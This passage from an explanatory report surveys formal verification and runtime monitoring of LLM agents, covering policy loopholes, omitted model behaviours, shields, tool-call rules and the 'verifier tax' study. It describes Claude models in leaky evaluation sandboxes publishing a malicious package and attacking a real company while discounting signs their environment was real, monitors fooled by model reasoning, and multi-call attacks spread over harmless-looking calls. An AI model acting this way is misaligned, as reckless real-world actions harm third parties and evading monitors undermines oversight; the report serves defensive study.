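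The 200 requirements were also more explicit than most real ones, because an LLM had written them from structured descriptions. Vatsa and colleagues then tried real requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management. They derived 316 requests from these documents and worked out the correct decision for each. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. GPT-6-Luna alone produced a vocabulary that could express 253 and policies that decided 109 correctly.

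### Other routes to the same harm

A correct translation can still leave a loophole if the original rule forbids an action instead of the harm it causes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a tool that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. One of its rules for a banking agent allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. In 288 tests with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, no money reached the attacker, but in eight the agent diverted the payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

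Spending limits have a similar problem. If the property forbids only single payments over $1,000 without approval, a harness that enforces it still lets the agent make three payments of $900. A better property limits the total amount c paid since the last approval, so that the forbidden states are those with c > 1,000. If the harness refuses any payment that would take c above 1,000, and approval resets c to 0, then c ≤ 1,000 is an inductive invariant.

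This property describes the harm more directly, but checking it requires a more complete and accurate model. If the agent can also order supplies on account, it can spend money without changing c. The model therefore has to include every tool that can spend money and describe each one correctly.

### What the model leaves out

Suppose the contract for the payment tool specifies that no money moves if the tool returns an error, but the bank may make the payment and the connection may drop before the bank's reply arrives. The agent sees an error, the harness leaves c at 0, and the agent tries again, this time successfully. After two attempts at $900, the bank has paid $1,800 but c is 900. The invariant still holds because it describes the harness's count, not the money in the account.

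An omission like this is the opposite of an abstraction, because the real system can do something that the model can't. A proof about the model therefore doesn't cover the real system.

Developers can compare the model's predictions with real runs, but a sample of runs can miss rare behaviour. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this problem in small simulated systems. An LLM writes a program that predicts what the system will do, and a test accepts the program if it agrees with a sample of random runs. A planner then uses the program to choose actions.

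In one example, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. If a single random run hits the wall with probability r, then N runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, as with rare leaks in testing. With the wall in its farthest position, r was 0.24%, so 100 runs would all miss it 79% of the time, and it would take about 1,900 runs to bring that chance below 1%.

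In Aguilar Martín's experiments, a planner whose model omitted the wall drove the cart into it in every episode. The cart got stuck there and lost essentially all the reward it could have earned. Random runs rarely reach the wall, but the planner heads for it because the faulty model predicts a large reward on the other side. Aguilar Martín also worked out where the acceptance test was thorough enough to rule out an error of this kind in a sufficiently smooth model. Only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in that region.

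More data helped only with simple obstacles. When the sample included contact with a wall or a similar one-dimensional stop, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a disc or a square, no model found the rule in any of 156 attempts, even though every sample included contact with the obstacle.

The effect may be weaker for a verified LLM agent, because the planner searches the faulty model itself for the best plan, whereas an LLM agent normally doesn't see the verifier's model. But an agent that keeps trying to finish a difficult task is still more likely than a random test to reach unusual states, and so is an attacker looking for a way in.

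### A sandbox with internet access

A false assumption about the world had real consequences in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated computer network. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the models able to reach the internet.

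In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose somebody had verified this environment beforehand, with "the model has broken into a real company's system" as the forbidden state. The transition system would have contained only simulated machines, so no run could have reached that state, whatever the model did. The proof would have been short and correct, but it would not have applied to the actual tests, because they did not take place in the system it described.

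In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This change does not affect the imagined proof, which was supposed to hold for any model. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

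The false assumption was also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed others that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

### Reviewing the rules

People who do a job are often the best reviewers of the rules that describe it. Someone who handles airline refunds may be more likely than a verification expert to know that customers upgrade a ticket to make it refundable. Reviewing Soteria's rules took He and colleagues only a few hours per benchmark, but those policies were already written down.

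*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule. This can catch a requirement that the LLM skipped, but neither this check nor enforcing the rules will recover one that nobody wrote down.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, as well as mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors to see whether the checks detect them. For the mail agent, a developer could delete the line that closes the gate after a read. If the proof still succeeds, something is wrong with the property or the model.

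### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

A property can hold vacuously, meaning the situation it describes never arises. Suppose that, because of a typo in the model, reading the secret never sets t=1. A send sets l=1 only if t=1, so l stays at 0 and the verifier reports that the agent is safe. It would also report this if the gate never opened and the agent could not send anything.

Contradictory assumptions are worse because they can make every safety property appear to hold. If one assumption requires the gate to start open and another requires it to start closed, the model has no initial state. The condition "false", which no state satisfies, then passes all three checks for an inductive invariant, whatever the safety property is.

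A developer can catch these errors by checking that the model allows runs that should be possible. For the mail agent, bounded model checking should find a run in which the agent reads the secret, gets approval and sends a message. If there is no such run, the proof of safety is little evidence that the agent is safe. AutoCedar similarly checks that each condition allows some requests but not all. It also checks that conditions that must hold together don't contradict each other.

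Such errors are common in rules written by LLMs. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop because they could not work as written. In one case, the LLM turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication. The agent could never have started work, yet a safety proof would have succeeded.

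Yu and colleagues found these defects with simple checks on the rules and the tool descriptions. They also replayed the rules on recordings of an unrestricted agent. In a development setting, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly. Such a high rate is a reason to inspect the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a policy.

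### Conservative models

When developers are unsure what a tool does, they can include every plausible outcome in the model. For the payment tool, b is the total the bank has actually paid since the last approval, and states with b > 1,000 are forbidden. After an error, the model allows b either to rise by the payment amount or to stay the same.

Bounded model checking now finds the problem in two steps, with two payments of $900 that both return errors. The developer can fix it by adding each payment to c before contacting the bank, and subtracting it only if the bank confirms that no money moved. The condition

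b ≤ c ≤ 1,000

is then an inductive invariant.

The disadvantage is that the agent may have to wait for the bank after a payment that actually failed. More cautious assumptions usually restrict the agent more in this way. If the model allows every tool to do anything, the only safe agent is one without tools. The developer also has to anticipate that an error can follow a successful payment, because the solver checks only the outcomes included in the model.

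### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

Some assumptions have to stay in the proof, but developers can list them and decide how to check each one. For the mail agent, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| Mail leaves only through the gate | Block all other outgoing connections, then try to make one from inside |
| Approval covers the message that the agent sends | Compare the two texts before every send |
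| Only the read tool can open the secret | Check the file's permissions whenever somebody adds or changes a tool |

Checking the proof's assumptions before a run is not enough if conditions can change during it. A monitoring program can stop the agent when an assumption breaks, but it has to act before the harm occurs. If it detects an open connection only after a secret has leaked, it can limit further damage, but the guarantee that the secret would not leak has already failed.

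Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both kinds of check. The company now asks its testing partners to verify that a sandbox is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. During Anthropic's own evaluations, a classifier looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

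Anthropic also recommends that prompts use instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

A program that checks assumptions should not rely on the agent's account of its surroundings. Anthropic tested monitors that review transcripts, including the model's reasoning, after a run. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A firewall that blocks every connection to an address outside the test network avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's reasoning as input.

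## What does blocking forbidden tool calls at run time add, and what does it cost?

A firewall is a simple runtime monitor that checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks any that would break a rule. A monitor follows only the current run, so it doesn't have to analyse the LLM or the other runs the LLM could have produced.

Safety properties suit this method because every violation shows up in a finite part of a run. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. No monitor can enforce a liveness property such as "the agent eventually answers". Monitors also can't enforce non-interference, because a violation consists of two runs and the monitor observes only one. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies non-interference, but it will block some harmless actions.

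Schneider describes such a monitor as a security automaton, which reads the system's actions one by one and changes state. If the automaton has no transition for the next action, the monitor stops the system before that action happens. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file and needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read".

The mail agent's gate works in the same way. Its flag f records which of two states the automaton is in.

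### What a monitor needs

A monitor can enforce a safety property only under three conditions.

**The monitor must check every relevant action.** Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the monitor's definition of "send" has to include them all.

**The monitor's record of the past must be correct.** The agent must not be able to change the monitor's flags, and the flags must match what the tools did. This matters most when no single call looks harmful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that each spread a violation over several harmless-looking calls. These attacks succeed more than 90% of the time. A monitor can catch them only if it tracks where the data in each call came from.

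**The monitor must be able to act before the harm occurs.** *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) separates actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login even though it can't prevent the failure. It can't enforce "answer every request within three minutes", because it can't stop time from passing. It can enforce a limit of 50 steps by halting the agent before step 51.

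Some monitors also rely on checks that make mistakes, such as a program that looks for personal data in a message. Suppose a leak has to get past two such programs, and each misses 1% of leaks. Both miss 0.01% of leaks if their mistakes are independent, but 1% if they fail on the same messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming anything about how the mistakes are related. The bound still depends on having the right error rates, and an attacker who looks for messages that the programs miss can make those rates much higher.

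### Acting before it is too late

Blocking the last bad step is enough for the mail agent, because not sending a message is always safe. In other systems, doing nothing can also lead to a forbidden state.

Suppose an agent rents a server for $50 an hour and must never spend more than $1,000. Shutting the server down takes three hours, which the agent also pays for. If the agent gives the order when the bill is $850, it ends up at exactly $1,000. If it waits until the bill is $900, it will exceed the limit whatever it does next. A monitor that steps in only when the next charge would exceed $1,000 therefore acts too late.

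*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem with a shield. The paper treats the agent and its environment as players in a game, which the environment wins if the system reaches a forbidden state. A program computes the winning region, the set of all states from which the agent can avoid forbidden states forever, whatever the environment does. In the server example, the region includes a running server with a bill of $850 but not one with a bill of $900.

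The shield then blocks only actions that could take the system out of this region. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. With the shield in place, the winning region is an inductive invariant, so the policy can be of any size or complexity.

The shield needs a model that covers everything the environment might do. If a shutdown sometimes takes four hours, a shield designed for three-hour shutdowns will act too late. Such a model is feasible for a server bill but much harder to build for an agent that browses the web or negotiates with customers.

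Some tools try to learn the model instead. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) counts how often each of an agent's actions leads to each outcome, and uses these counts to build a probabilistic transition system that it updates as the agent works. Storm, the probabilistic model checker that Gross and colleagues used for LLM policies, then calculates figures such as the chance that the agent will finish its task. In an example with a bug-repairing agent, a very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can alert a person or end the run.

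Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and doesn't measure whether it makes agents safer. Developers have to define the states by hand, and the probabilities come from past runs, so a new kind of attack may not affect the forecast until it has succeeded. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a similar model, learned before deployment, and adds a warning to the agent's prompt when the forecast crosses a set threshold. The warning can steer the agent away from danger early, but unlike a shield, it only works if the LLM heeds it.

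### Rules for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing monitors. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have the LLM reconsider.

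They tested the language on three kinds of agent:

- **Programming.** In 750 tests with risky instructions, the agent tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, and a reviewer judged 58 of the flagged ones harmless. In two categories, with 58 other programs, no rule fired because the code did not contain the expected fault. Excluding these, the rules flagged 91%.
- **Household robots.** Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those that would break objects. With rules, it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
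- **Driving.** The rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

Checking a rule took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the programming and household agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. Wang and colleagues wrote the programming rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering plants.

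### Measuring and training compliance

Developers can also use a monitor's rules to score and train an agent. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write weighted rules in a form of temporal logic. An agent's compliance score is the weighted share of rules that its run satisfies. Before each tool call, the monitor checks whether adding the call to the run so far would break a rule. It can check a rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" only when the run ends.

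Two ways of responding to violations were tested on seven LLMs, using artificial arithmetic tasks that needed 2 to 50 tool calls. "Block-and-warn" blocks the call and explains why, but allows the call if the agent repeats it. It raised compliance for five models and lowered it slightly for the other two. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and it lowered compliance for three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 under block-and-warn. It fell to 0.53 under soft-block because ending the run early also prevented the agent from completing required steps.

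Block-and-warn corrects mistakes but is not a safety barrier. A monitor for the mail agent would have to block a forbidden send even if the agent repeats the call.

Elkoussy and Perez then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with compliance as half of its reward. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It also improved on patterns of tool use that were absent from training. Training like this should reduce how often the monitor has to block a call, but the trained model still broke many rules, so training can't replace the monitor.

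### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action doesn't show the agent how to complete its task safely. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each with every combination of two small open models and three designs, for 2,970 runs.

In the simplest of the three designs, the LLM calls tools directly. The other two add a planning step and a verifier, which is the same LLM with a different prompt. The verifier can reject a proposed call and give a reason. In the stricter of these two designs, it also receives the company's policy rules. After three rejections in a row, the harness executes the agent's last proposed call anyway, which happened in 28 runs.

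The table compares direct tool calls with the stricter verifier. "Safe" means that the agent completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Model and tasks | Completed, direct | Safe, direct | Completed, verifier | Safe, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
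| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the best-known result, verifiers blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The 94% figure comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks. The table also shows that the rate of safe and correct completion was as low or lower without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rate.

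Much of the problem was a kind of violation the verifier was not set up to stop. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up or otherwise unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The verifier would probably have allowed the lookup, because its prompt told it to approve every search for a customer's ID. The 94% figure therefore can't include most of these violations.

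The agents also recovered poorly after a rejection, though they completed few tasks even without one. In the designs with a verifier, they completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error, and 7.7% when there was both a rejection and a tool error. These rates include unsafe successes.

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct tool calls. Some of the extra tokens come from the planning step, so verification alone adds fewer.

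Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication, since the finding rests on this single study. Both models are far weaker than the best current ones. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to reject any identifier the agent has not retrieved earlier in the session, but they didn't test this.

### When blocking helps the agent succeed

Checks in ordinary code have done better on a newer version of the airline benchmark. Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it.

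They added four gates that read the database before each change and reject calls that break a rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they didn't repeat that test. Blocking helped because the forbidden call was often the mistake that made the task fail. For example, an agent that should refuse a cancellation fails the task once it cancels the flight.

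Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The gates made little difference in a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden changes. Success in this study depends only on the final state of the database, so its figures can't be compared with the safe success rates in the verifier-tax study.

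A verified plan can also help an agent recover from a blocked call, which may explain part of Soteria's higher success rate.

### When is a monitor enough?

A monitor is enough when a specific tool call causes the harm, the monitor can reliably detect that call, and refusing it is safe. An unapproved payment over $1,000 fits this description. A few lines of code can block it, and a developer can test that code thoroughly without a model checker.

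Schneider points out that a program needs no monitor if it has been proved to obey the rule. Nobody can prove this for a large LLM, so an agent that might break an important rule needs a monitor. Prior verification is most useful for checking the monitor itself. For example, bounded model checking found the leak through the mail agent's faulty summary tool, but the monitor would not have reported it.

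The case for verification is stronger when the monitor must track more tools, agents and shared memory, since each can make the monitor's flags wrong, and when blocking a call can do harm. For example, if an agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another, blocking the deposit leaves the customer without the money. A model checker can look for such states before deployment. The developer can then make the two calls a single action or require the monitor to check both before allowing the first.
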